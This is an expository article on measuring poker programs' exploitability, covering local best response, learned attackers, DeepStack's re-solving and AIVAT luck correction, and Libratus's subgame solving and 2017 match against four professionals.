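Hyperborean 2009 was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008 but lost no more to Cepheus. CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, but its developers solved it for the strategy least exploitable in the real game. This cut exploitability by two-thirds but made no visible difference against Cepheus. Similarly, the equilibrium caller in the clairvoyance game did not punish a player who bluffed too often. The losses are also too small to detect in an ordinary match. After 100,000 hands without duplicate dealing, the margin of error would be 31 mbb/hand, more than any loss in the table.

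Visitors to the project's website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. To keep lucky players from passing as skilled ones, the researchers ranked the 821 most active usernames by their results on half of their hands and scored them on the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/hand, about four times as much as Polaris did. These were self-selected visitors rather than professionals, but their results show how much an equilibrium strategy can win from people without any study of how they play.

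### How local best response works

For no-limit hold'em, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, settled for a cheap attacker. LBR plays ordinary hands of poker against the program under test. It doesn't see the program's cards, but it can look up how the program would act with any cards it might hold. LBR plays a hand as follows:

1. At the start, give equal probability to every pair of cards the program could hold.
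2. After each action by the program, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the program takes this action with that pair. Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the program's exact range.
3. On LBR's turn, work out how often its own cards would win against that range if both players only checked or called from here on. This gives the value of calling. Folding is worth zero.
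4. For each bet size under consideration, look up how often the program would fold to it and which hands it would keep. The value of the bet is the pot times the chance of a fold, plus the average result against the remaining hands, again with no further betting.
5. Take the action with the highest value.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips on the river, nobody has bet, and LBR's hand beats 30% of the program's range. Checking is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 chips. The program would fold 70% of its range to a bet of 100 and call with the other 30%, all of which beats LBR's hand. The bet is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 chips, so LBR bluffs.

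The average amount LBR wins over many hands is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. LBR makes only legal moves and never uses the hidden cards, so on average it can't win more than a best response. It can win much less, because it looks just one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling give the example of a program that calls every bet. The best response waits until all the cards are out, then goes all-in with any hand more likely to win than lose, which earns about 50,000 mbb/hand. LBR goes all-in as soon as it is more likely to win than lose, even before the flop, and wins only 34,000. When the researchers made LBR check or call through the first two rounds, it won 49,000.

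### The audit of the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested two older no-limit versions of Hyperborean, as well as Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 competition. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was missing because its developers couldn't support the test in time. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished all hands but modelled only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/hand. In results marked "last two rounds", LBR only checked or called before the turn.

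| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Use 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Use 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

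Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/hand to some version of LBR, more than four times the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand. Yet less than 24 mbb/hand had separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches against each other. Even an LBR that never bet won at least 407 mbb/hand by choosing when to call and when to fold.

Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, but LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. This suggests that Act1 was less exploitable, but doesn't prove it, because LBR's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. The third row shows how such comparisons can mislead. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, LBR bet too early and won only 619 mbb/hand from Hyperborean 2013, less than it had won without betting at all. If the researchers had tested only that version of LBR, Hyperborean would have looked less exploitable than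 a program that always folds.

Most of the losses came from card abstraction. The programs almost always had pot-sized and all-in bets in their own abstractions, so in the second row there was little or nothing to translate. They had also come close to equilibrium within their abstract games. The remaining error came from treating different hands as the same, and that alone lost them thousands of mbb/hand. Letting LBR use bets from outside the abstraction added comparatively little. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 4,743 mbb/hand with the program's own bet sizes and 5,062 with all 56, and against the 2014 version the extra sizes didn't help. In programs of this type, misread raises like Claudico's were probably a smaller problem than card abstraction.

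Removing card abstraction did not make the programs hard to exploit. The program that distinguished every hand beat LBR by 536 mbb/hand when LBR used only the program's own bet sizes. An exact best response limited to those sizes would have won 90, so LBR's bound was useless here. When LBR could use other sizes, the program lost 2,403 mbb/hand. LBR won 1,849 with a handful of unfamiliar bets, such as the minimum and two, four or eight times the pot. Randomised translation, the kind Claudico used, reduced the 2,403 loss only to about 1,981. A program with limited memory had to choose between fine card distinctions and a wide range of bets, and it was badly exploitable either way. Lisý and Bowling concluded that low exploitability would require a different approach, and LBR did fail against DeepStack, which solves small parts of the game as it plays.

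### An attacker who can read the program

These losses are far larger than anything people have won from such programs. The professionals beat Claudico by about 92 mbb/hand, roughly 3% of what LBR won from related programs. The comparison is rough, since nobody ran LBR on Claudico, which also recalculated its river play. But a large gap is to be expected, because LBR with 56 bet sizes may look up more than 70,000 of the program's probabilities before a single decision, while a human opponent sees one action at a time and sees the program's cards only if the hand reaches a showdown. Johanson and colleagues had likewise cautioned that an adversary who doesn't know a limit program's complete strategy in advance is unlikely to win the full amount.

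The audit shows that Slumbot and Act1 were not close to equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy is safe even from an opponent who knows all of it. It doesn't predict what a program will lose in a match or show that folding would be better play. A program that always folds loses 750 mbb/hand to every opponent, while Slumbot and Act1 roughly broke even against other strong programs.

How real the danger is depends mostly on access to the program. LBR requires no poker knowledge beyond the five steps above, and a batch of 1,000 hands with all 56 bet sizes took at most about eight hours on a computing cluster. Anyone with a copy of one of these programs could have repeated the attack. The four professionals' results are weak evidence of how a program would do against this kind of opponent, because they could not have carried out the attack by taking notes over two weeks.

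### Attackers that learn

LBR relies on a poker rule of thumb that assumes betting stops after the next action. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced this rule with training. Once the program's strategy is fixed, its moves are part of the environment, so finding a best response becomes a one-player problem that reinforcement learning can try to solve by trial and error. The paper's attacker combines a neural network with a search over possible continuations. Like LBR, it uses the program's probabilities to work out which hidden cards are likely.

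The researchers first checked the method on liar's dice and six-card Leduc poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. The neural-network attackers found between 86% and 97% of the true value. One target in Leduc poker was a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It lost 0.72 chips per hand to a near-equilibrium strategy but about 2.2 to the learned attacker. By the exact calculation, it was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing actions at random.

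In limit hold'em, neither attacker was better against every opponent. The learned attacker reached 99% of the exact worst-case loss against random play, while LBR reached only 65%. LBR did better against a program that always calls, reaching 99% to the learned attacker's 69%, because its assumption about future betting describes that opponent exactly. Since every attacker gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss, an auditor can run several and keep the largest result. Timbers and colleagues also trained their attacker to exploit their own trained version of the board-game program AlphaZero, and other researchers later found attacks on much stronger Go programs.

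Learned best responses can also be used in training. *ApproxED* (2023) applies them to games with continuous choices, adjusting the players' strategies to reduce what the learned attackers can win. For testing, Timbers and colleagues suggest recording how much training an attacker needs as well as how much it wins. This would distinguish the two chess programs in Schmid's comparison, since an attacker would take far longer to learn to beat the strong one.

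## DeepStack, 2016: thirty-three professionals and the removal of luck from the score

DeepStack came from the University of Alberta group behind Cepheus and LBR, working with researchers in Prague. It computes a new strategy at every decision, uses it for one action and then discards it, whereas Claudico stored a strategy for the whole game. In late 2016 DeepStack beat a pool of 33 professionals by 492 mbb/hand, about ten times what professionals consider a sizable edge. That figure depends heavily on who the professionals were. The study's more lasting contribution may be AIVAT, a scoring method that made it possible to judge a match of only 3,000 hands against one person.

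### Continual re-solving

Claudico's river solver assumed that the opponent had followed a particular strategy earlier in the hand, so an opponent who had played differently could exploit it. DeepStack instead carries only two lists from one decision to the next. The first is its own range, and the second gives the amount the opponent could expect to win from that point with each pair of cards they might hold.

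DeepStack treats the opponent's values as ceilings. It looks for a way to play the rest of the hand in which the opponent can't earn more than the listed value for any cards they might hold. If it succeeds, the opponent has gained nothing by steering play into this situation. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where the first player chooses in secret, each choice is worth 0 to the first player in equilibrium, so all three ceilings are 0. Always replying with rock would make paper worth 1, which is above its ceiling. Only a reply that gives all three options equal probability keeps every choice within its ceiling, so the solver recovers the equilibrium.

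Schmid explains that the program enforces the ceilings by adding one move to the start of the game it is about to solve. For each hand, the opponent can either take the listed value and stop, or play on. The opponent will play on only with hands that earn more that way. CFR then solves this enlarged game as usual, which pushes DeepStack towards a strategy against which playing on is no better than stopping.

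Moravčík and colleagues give three rules for keeping the lists up to date:

- After its own action, DeepStack adjusts its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's values with the ones it has just computed for that action.
- After a new shared card, it drops the hands that the card makes impossible and takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution.
- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

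The third rule works because each listed value allows for the opponent's best available action, so it remains a valid ceiling whichever action the opponent takes. DeepStack therefore doesn't need action translation and cannot get the pot size wrong the way Claudico did. If the opponent bets 10,000 chips into a pot of 5,000, DeepStack solves its next game with 15,000 in the pot, even if its earlier calculations did not include a bet of that size.

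### A neural network in place of later play

Solving to the end of the hand is practical only on the last two betting rounds. Before that, DeepStack looks ahead to the end of the current round and uses a neural network to estimate what would follow. Chess programs similarly use a function that assigns one number to each position. In poker, one number is not enough, because the value of a hand depends on what both players are likely to hold. DeepStack's network takes the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges as input, and outputs a value for every hand each player could have. The program has to query the network again on each pass of CFR because the ranges change.

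The researchers trained DeepStack's networks without any human games. They generated ten million random situations just after the turn card, solved each one with a few bet sizes, and trained a network to reproduce the resulting values. This took more than 175 years of processor time, spread over 6,144 cores. They then solved a million random flop situations, using the turn network to estimate the values of later play, and trained a second network on the results.

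Limiting the depth cuts the roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷, which is still far too many. DeepStack also limits the actions it considers to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. That leaves about ten million decision points, which one consumer graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Suppose the error in the network's values is less than ε and each solution uses T passes of CFR. Theorem 1 of the DeepStack paper states that the exploitability of the resulting strategy is then less than

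k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. With a good enough network and enough computing, continual re-solving therefore comes as close to equilibrium as anyone wants.

However, the theorem assumes that the lookahead includes every legal action, so it doesn't cover the version that played the professionals. If the opponent's best bet is missing, the solver can underestimate what the opponent could earn with a given hand, and a ceiling based on that estimate no longer limits the opponent's real winnings. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the short list of bets voids the guarantee. They also took the opponent's values from self-play instead of the best response that the proof requires, because self-play values had worked better in small tests.

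Even without these shortcuts, the theorem would not give a useful bound. In the proof, k₂ is proportional to the number of decision situations in the lookahead, which is in the millions. Dividing that by the square root of 1,000 or 2,000 passes leaves a bound far above 200 big blinds, the most a player can lose in a hand. The theorem shows the method is sound in principle, but evidence about the program itself has to come from tests.

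The main test was LBR, which looks up a program's probabilities and plans one action ahead. LBR found no weakness in DeepStack and lost to it by 383 to 775 mbb/hand in all four settings the researchers tried. One of these targeted the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its network. Abstraction-based programs had lost more than 3,000 mbb/hand to LBR. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked their particular faults, but LBR can miss weaknesses that take more than one action to exploit.

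A program's result against LBR may be a poor guide to whether it will beat other programs. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) rebuilt DeepStack from its published description. Like the original, their copy beat LBR, but it lost to Slumbot, which plays from a stored strategy, by 63 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. That loss is only 1.6 standard errors, so it may have been bad luck, and the copy may have differed from the original in ways that mattered. Even so, the copy failed to beat Slumbot, whose 2016 version had lost to LBR by about 4,000 mbb/hand.

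### The study and its raw score

The International Federation of Poker recruited the players through its member organisations. The researchers accepted only people who described themselves as professional poker players when they registered, which gave them 33 players from 17 countries. Each player had four weeks between 7 November and 12 December 2016 to play 3,000 hands online, at up to four tables at once. The top three finishers won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

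Only 11 players completed their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. The other 22 played between 7 and 1,901 hands before stopping, and all 33 together played 44,852. The prizes may partly explain why so many stopped early. A DeepStack opponent with no hope of a top-three place had no financial reason to concentrate or continue, whereas every professional in Pittsburgh was guaranteed at least $10,000 and could earn more by losing less.

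DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220. This is more than four standard errors above zero, so luck can't explain the overall win. Chip counts are much less informative for individual players, whose raw scores over 3,000 hands had margins of error between 575 and 1,019 mbb/hand, more than ten times a sizable edge. Duplicate dealing removes only part of the luck and would have needed pairs of players on matching schedules, so the researchers used AIVAT instead.

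### How AIVAT removes luck

AIVAT uses a control variate, a quantity that rises and falls with the luck in a result but has a known average. Subtracting its deviation from that average removes the shared luck and leaves the expected result unchanged. If the control variate and the result have correlation ρ, the best such correction shrinks the spread of results to √(1 − ρ²) of its original size. A correlation of 0.9 removes 56% of the spread, and 0.99 removes 86%.

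In poker, the control variate comes from a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any situation. Suppose the next card has a one in four chance of being a heart. The value function estimates that the program will win 900 chips if a heart comes and 100 if not, for an average of 300. If a heart comes, the program has gained 600 chips by luck, so AIVAT subtracts 600 from its score. If not, AIVAT adds 200. The correction averages ¼ × (−600) + ¾ × 200 = 0.

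AIVAT treats the program's own random choices in the same way. Suppose the heart comes and the program bets or checks with equal probability, and the value function gives 1,000 chips for the bet and 800 for the check. The average is 900, so AIVAT subtracts 100 if the program bets. If the program then wins 1,500 chips, its adjusted score is 1,500 − 600 − 100 = 800.

The corrections average zero even if the value function is wrong. If a heart is really worth only 500 chips, the corrections are still −600 and +200. A poor value function removes less luck, but it doesn't favour either side. The evaluator does need the exact probability of each card and of each action by the program. The opponent's probabilities are unknown, so AIVAT makes no correction for a human who bluffs at a lucky moment.

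An evaluator who knows the program's strategy can also replace the cards it held with an average over all the cards it would have played the same way, as Johanson did with the Polaris logs. In the clairvoyance game, for example, when the equilibrium bettor bets, two hands in three are winners and one is a bluff. The average over those hands is (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1 chip if the caller calls, and also 1 chip if the caller folds. A check is worth 0. The bettor bets three-quarters of the time, so the average before the choice is 0.75, and AIVAT subtracts 0.25 after a bet and adds 0.75 after a check. Every hand then scores exactly 0.75, the true value, whatever the cards are and whatever the caller does, so one hand would be enough to measure this bettor's win rate.

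The correction is imperfect in no-limit hold'em, but it still removes much of the luck. In tests between programs with stacks of 100 big blinds, Burch and colleagues found that correcting for the cards alone cut the spread per hand from 13 big blinds to about 11. Averaging over the program's possible hands as well cut it to 8, and the full method, which also corrects for the program's random choices, cut it to 4. Those tests used a crude value function. With DeepStack's much better estimates, Moravčík and colleagues report an 85% cut in standard deviation, though the margins they publish for the whole study imply 82%. With an 85% cut, each hand is as informative as 44 unadjusted hands, so a match of 3,000 hands is equivalent to about 130,000 unadjusted ones.

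### What the adjusted scores show about the professionals

Over the whole study, the adjusted figure was 486 ± 40 mbb/hand, almost the same as the raw one but far more precise. For individual players, the two figures often differed. The table gives DeepStack's win rate against each of the 11 finishers, with 95% margins of error.

| Player | Raw win rate, mbb/hand | Adjusted win rate, mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|
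| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 174 ± 667 | 139 ± 97 |
| Ivan Shabalin | 153 ± 633 | 170 ± 99 |
| Lucas Schaumann | 160 ± 576 | 207 ± 87 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Antonio Parlavecchio | 1,096 ± 962 | 618 ± 212 |
| Pol Dmit | 883 ± 793 | 1,008 ± 156 |
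| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

Sturc finished about 1,545 big blinds ahead of DeepStack, an average of 515 mbb/hand. After adjusting for luck, DeepStack was ahead by 70 mbb/hand, though not by a statistically significant margin. The gap between the two scores is about two standard errors of the raw score, which is not surprising for the luckiest of 11 players. Lesnoy also finished ahead in chips and would have placed second among the finishers on that measure, but came eighth on the adjusted scores, which decided the prizes. DeepStack's win was statistically significant against only 4 of the 11 players on raw scores, but against all except Sturc on adjusted scores.

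DeepStack's win rate against the finishers ranged from 70 to 1,009 mbb/hand, and the margins of error on the adjusted scores are far too small for luck to explain that range. Sethi, Dmit and Youwei Qin (who stopped after 1,759 hands) all lost significantly more than the 750 mbb/hand they would have lost by folding every hand. Together, the 22 players who stopped early lost about 740 mbb/hand, roughly the same as folding. Some may have been weak at this form of poker, and some may have stopped trying.

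The usual objection to the study is that the professionals were not heads-up specialists. A professional may earn a living in tournaments or at tables of six or nine, where long two-player contests with 200 big blinds are rare. Moravčík and colleagues describe the four people who later played Libratus as "professional heads-up poker specialists", but they don't describe their own participants that way. When Zarick and colleagues tried to check their copy of DeepStack against the published hands, they found that many of DeepStack's opponents had played far from what programs and professionals regard as sound strategy. They therefore compared only opening moves, which an opponent cannot influence.

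The objection does not invalidate the result. DeepStack still won about 154 mbb/hand on average against the six strongest finishers, three times a sizable edge, although choosing the six after seeing the scores makes them look slightly better than they were. But the objection does make the 486 figure unreliable as a measure of DeepStack's strength, because an equilibrium program wins through its opponents' errors and so wins more against a weaker pool. The players all earned money from poker, but their results against DeepStack differed by more than 900 mbb/hand. The study supports the claim that DeepStack beat most of these players, but not that it would have beaten the specialists who beat Claudico.

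### When the value function comes from the match itself

AIVAT's corrections average zero only if the value function doesn't depend on the cards whose luck it is used to correct for. An evaluator who knows that the heart was dealt could value a heart at 0 chips and any other card at 800. The average would be 600, and AIVAT would add 600 chips to the program's score instead of subtracting 600.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, used an optimiser to choose the value of every situation that came up in 10,000 published hands between Pluribus, a six-player poker program, and 13 professionals. When they set it to minimise the variance of the scores, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. When they set it to maximise statistical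 significance instead, they obtained for each player one value function that showed a win and another that showed a loss on the same hands, both with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰.

They propose fixing the value function before seeing the match data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they do not dispute the original Pluribus evaluation, which Sandholm co-wrote. DeepStack's networks also predate its matches. But a reader can't tell from an adjusted score alone when the value function was fixed, so an evaluator needs to show this as well as how much luck the function removed.

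Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, proved that a weaker rule is enough. The value function can keep learning during a match, provided the version that scores each hand has learned only from earlier hands. They also address the false results that come from checking the score repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks good. In their simulation of two equally good players, an evaluator who did this with ordinary confidence intervals declared a false winner 61% of the time. They propose wider intervals designed to remain valid however often the evaluator checks. The faster of their two versions is only approximately valid, and on resampled poker hands with AIVAT scores it gave false positives about 12% of the time, against a target of 5%.

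Kim and Sandholm also estimated the value function's uncertainty for each hand and gave uncertain hands less weight, since a value function is more reliable in some situations than in others. On the Pluribus data, this cut the standard error from 99 mbb/hand with equal weights to 75, so the same precision took 43% fewer hands. But the equal-weight version was less precise than simply counting chips, which had a standard error of 88. Compared with counting chips, the reduction in hands is about 27%.

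This weighting can bias the estimate. If the value function is least certain in large pots, for example, the weighting counts those pots too little and underrates a player who does well in them. Kim and Sandholm estimated the bias at only 3 mbb/hand for their main model. With two simpler models, however, the weighting moved Pluribus's estimated win rate from −80 mbb/hand to about 0, and they estimated the bias at 80 mbb/hand, more than the standard error of 74.

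## Libratus, 2017: twenty days against four specialists

In January 2017, a program named Libratus beat four heads-up specialists by 147 mbb/hand over 120,000 hands, in the Pittsburgh casino where Claudico had lost. Using specialists avoided the usual objection to DeepStack's study, that its professionals mostly played other forms of poker. The players also had twenty days to look for weaknesses, but a supercomputer was repairing some of those weaknesses overnight, so the program they were studying kept changing.

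Brown and Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon after abandoning Claudico's design. It combines a strategy computed in advance, a solver that refines this strategy during each hand, and a self-improver that extends it between playing days.

### The blueprint

Brown and Sandholm call the advance strategy the blueprint in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Like Claudico's strategy, it is the solution to an abstraction. On the first two betting rounds, it treats every hand separately and includes many bet sizes. On the turn, an algorithm sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, an average of 22 per group. On the river, it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million, or about 1,900 per group. Lisý and Bowling had shown how much a program can lose by grouping hands, but on the turn and river Libratus uses the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand is worth, not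 to choose its actions.

The developers solved the abstraction with a sampled form of CFR. In each simulated hand, one player tries every action and updates its regrets, while the other plays its current strategy. In the second half of the run, the program usually skipped actions whose regret was already very negative, which made the computation about three times faster. Skipping also reduced the harm from grouping hands. All hands in a group share one strategy, and the best play for each hand influences it. With skipping, hands that a sensible player would already have folded no longer affect the shared strategy.

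The whole project took about 25 million core-hours, according to Brown and Sandholm. The blueprint accounted for six million, subgame solving and self-improvement for about three million each, and experiments for the rest.

### Why a subgame can't be solved alone

When play reaches the turn, Libratus computes a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand (the "subgame"). *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show why Libratus can't find this strategy by looking at the subgame alone.

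One player, the owner, sees how a coin has landed and can either sell it or play. If the owner sells, they gain $0.50 on average if the coin shows heads and lose $0.50 on average if it shows tails. If the owner plays, the other player guesses heads or tails. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

If the guesser always says heads, the owner sells heads for $0.50 and plays tails for $1, an average of $0.75. If the guesser always says tails, the owner averages $0.25. The guesser's best strategy is to say heads a quarter of the time. On average, the owner then earns $0.50 by playing heads and loses $0.50 by playing tails, the same as by selling, so the owner's overall average is zero.

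If the sale values are swapped, so that selling tails earns $0.50 and selling heads loses $0.50, the guesser should say heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing stage hasn't changed. The right frequency depends on the value of a sale that didn't happen, so a solver given only the guessing stage can't find it.

### Alternative payoffs

Suppose the guesser starts with a flawed blueprint for the original game, under which it says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits $1. The blueprint also assumes that the owner plays 75% of heads and 50% of tails. An unsafe solver, like the one Claudico used on the river, treats this assumption as fact and calculates that a coin in play is heads 60% of the time, so it always says heads. An owner who plays only tails then averages $0.75, whereas the blueprint would have held the owner to $0.50.

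A safe solver, like DeepStack's, works on an augmented subgame, in which the opponent can take an alternative payoff instead of playing on. Here the alternative payoffs are what playing is worth against the blueprint's guesses, $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. If the guesser says heads with probability p, playing is worth 1 − 2p dollars with heads and 2p − 1 with tails. Neither value exceeds its alternative payoff as long as p is between 1/2 and 3/4. One safe method maximises the smaller of the two margins by which playing falls below the alternative payoff, which gives p = 5/8 and cuts the owner's average to $0.375.

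This is better than the blueprint but still far from the best strategy, because the limit for heads is too strict. An owner who plays heads gives up a sale worth $0.50, so the guesser can let playing heads earn up to $0.50 without making it attractive. Adding credit for the forgone sale moves p to 1/2 and the owner's average to $0.25. Libratus gives its opponents' hands the same kind of credit. In hold'em, players should fold a two and a seven of different suits immediately, so the solver can loosen the limit for an opponent who reaches the turn with that hand.

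| How the guesser chooses | Says heads | Owner's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with 1/4 forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | Always | $0.75 |
| Safe solving, payoffs from the blueprint | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| The same, with credit for the forgone sale | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Safe solving, payoffs from equilibrium | 1/4 | $0 |

The last row shows why good estimates are so valuable. If the alternative payoffs are the equilibrium values, $0.50 and −$0.50, only p = 1/4 satisfies both limits, so the solver finds the equilibrium strategy from only what it is worth to the opponent.

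### What the theorem bounds

Earlier safe methods set each payoff at or above what the opponent could earn against the blueprint. This guaranteed that the new strategy would be no more exploitable than the blueprint, but tended to make play overly cautious. Libratus instead uses estimates of the equilibrium values, which can in principle make it more exploitable than its blueprint.

The theorem in the Libratus paper limits this risk. It compares the strategy found by solving the subgames separately with the least exploitable strategy the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. If every estimate of what the opponent can earn against the least exploitable strategy is off by at most Δ, the separately solved strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable. In the coin game, suppose the estimates are $0.40 and −$0.40 instead of $0.50 and −$0.50, so Δ is 10 cents. The solver then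 chooses heads 30% of the time, and the owner can win 5 cents on average, which is within the theorem's limit of 20 cents.

The theorem gives no numerical bound for hold'em because nobody can measure Δ, the largest error for any hand in any subgame, without the strategy that the program is trying to approximate. Some evidence suggests that values are easier to estimate than strategies. In a simplified poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% of the full size. Its strategies were exploitable for 112 mbb/hand in one seat and 21 in the other, yet it estimated the value of the game at 35 mbb/hand, close to the true value of 37. However, the value of the game is an average over all hands, while the theorem depends on the largest error for any single hand.

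Libratus also deliberately departed from the theorem. According to a note in the paper, it used unsafe solving once in each hand, when play first reached the turn, because this often works well and requires less precomputation. It used safe solving only after that.

### A new solution for every bet

Each time the opponent bet on the turn or river, Libratus solved a new subgame that included the actual bet, a method Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving. For each hand, the alternative payoff was what the opponent could have earned with the best bet already in the abstraction. This was meant to make an unusual bet size no more profitable than an ordinary one. The calculation also started from the real pot, which avoided the mistake behind Claudico's two bad folds. On the first two rounds, Libratus still relied mostly on action translation, but with more bet sizes to choose from.

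At the first solve in each hand, the program also raised or lowered all the bet sizes it would consider by a random percentage of up to 8%, so the players kept facing slightly different bets.

The developers tested these methods on poker games small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly. The first experiment compared ways of handling the later part of the hand and included no unfamiliar bets. The table gives exploitability in mbb/hand.

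| Game | No subgame solving | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round hold'em | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round hold'em | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

(The subgame-solving paper gives the first row at a tenth of these values, but the comparison between methods is the same.) Unsafe solving did best in the small game but made the program almost ten times as exploitable in the large one. This harm occurred only with the most detailed blueprint. With two cruder blueprints for the same large game, Brown and Sandholm found that unsafe solving cut exploitability from 284 to 66 and from 165 to 38, so a developer who had tested only those two would have thought the method reliable.

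In the second experiment, the opponent could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot, but the program's abstraction lacked the three-quarters bet. When the program used the same type of translation as Claudico, this one omission made it exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand, nearly twice what a player loses by folding every hand of hold'em. Nested unsafe solving reduced this to 148 mbb/hand, and nested safe solving reduced it to 119.

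### Why rounding away rare actions can mislead

Claudico's developers had rounded small action probabilities down to zero. Libratus did not do this on the last two rounds, even though rounding had improved results against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner. The Libratus blueprint lost to that program by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand without rounding and similar post-processing on the last two rounds, and won by 18 ± 21 with them. The gain of 26 is about two standard errors.

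Rounding can help because CFR has to stop before it fully converges, which leaves some rare actions over from early passes. These actions, such as folding a winning hand 1% of the time, lose money against everyone. But rounding also removes rare actions that keep the player unpredictable.

In the clairvoyance game, if the bet is only 5% of the pot, the equilibrium bettor bluffs with about one losing hand in 21. A program that rounds this frequency to zero never bluffs. Against the equilibrium caller, it still earns about 0.524 chips per hand, the same as the equilibrium bettor. But a caller who notices the change will fold to every bet, and the program's earnings will drop to 0.5. Testing against a fixed opponent would therefore show the benefits of rounding but miss this loss. Brown and Sandholm likewise report that removing rare actions improves results against programs that don't adjust,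 but makes a strategy more predictable and so more exploitable.

Nested solving improved results more than rounding did. Without post-processing on the last two rounds, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand. It still won by 59 ± 28 mbb/hand when it used only bet sizes from Baby Tartanian8's own abstraction, so most of its advantage didn't come from unfamiliar bets.

### The self-improver

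Because Libratus still translated bets early in the hand, the players could look for sizes that it translated badly. The self-improver was meant to close these gaps. After each day's play, it chose three first-round bet sizes based on how often the four players had used them and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight on the supercomputer and added each solution that had converged well enough by morning to the blueprint. At three a night, it could have added at most 57 solutions over the match.

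Sandholm told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that the aim was to make the program less exploitable rather than have it learn to exploit its opponents. The developers wrote in a public question session (No-Limit-AI, 2017, *Science AMA Series*) that the program didn't study the players' cards, even when they were revealed. One version of the nightly calculation came closer to modelling the opponents, because it assumed that they would always use the new bet size. Libratus applied the result only if they used that size most of the time.

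Press accounts made the self-improver sound more general than it was. Communications of the ACM described a program that constantly evaluated the success of its strategies and changed the unproductive ones. According to the technical papers, the self-improver selected bets by how often the players made them and how far they were from the bet sizes already in the program's strategy, without checking whether they had made money. It wouldn't have detected other kinds of faults, such as the program folding too often to a bet size already in its strategy.

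### The match

The players were Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay (McCauley in the paper) and Jimmy Chou. Les and Kim had also played Claudico. The match ran from 11 to 30 January and again used duplicate dealing. Each player was guaranteed $20,000 of the $200,000 prize fund, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Sandholm had expected even odds. Betting sites made Libratus a 4-to-1 underdog, Brown told The Christian Science Monitor (*Bot makes poker pros fold*).

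The four players studied Libratus together. In Spice and Allen (2017), *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, Chou said they shared notes and tips every day. In the evenings, they reviewed hand records that the university supplied, according to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). Libratus led from the start, but after six days the players were within $50,000 in chips of it.

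That night, they agreed to re-raise every hand before the flop, using a particular size they thought Libratus handled badly. "We just fired off all day doing that," Les told Engadget. Kim called it a crazy strategy they would never use online. It failed, though both players said bad luck contributed. By the end of the ninth day, Libratus was 459,154 chips ahead.

Chou thought the program was learning from them. Whenever they found a weakness, he said, "the weakness disappears the next day". Some players suspected that Libratus was playing differently against each of them or adapting to their styles during play. Sandholm denied that it was working out counters to individual players.

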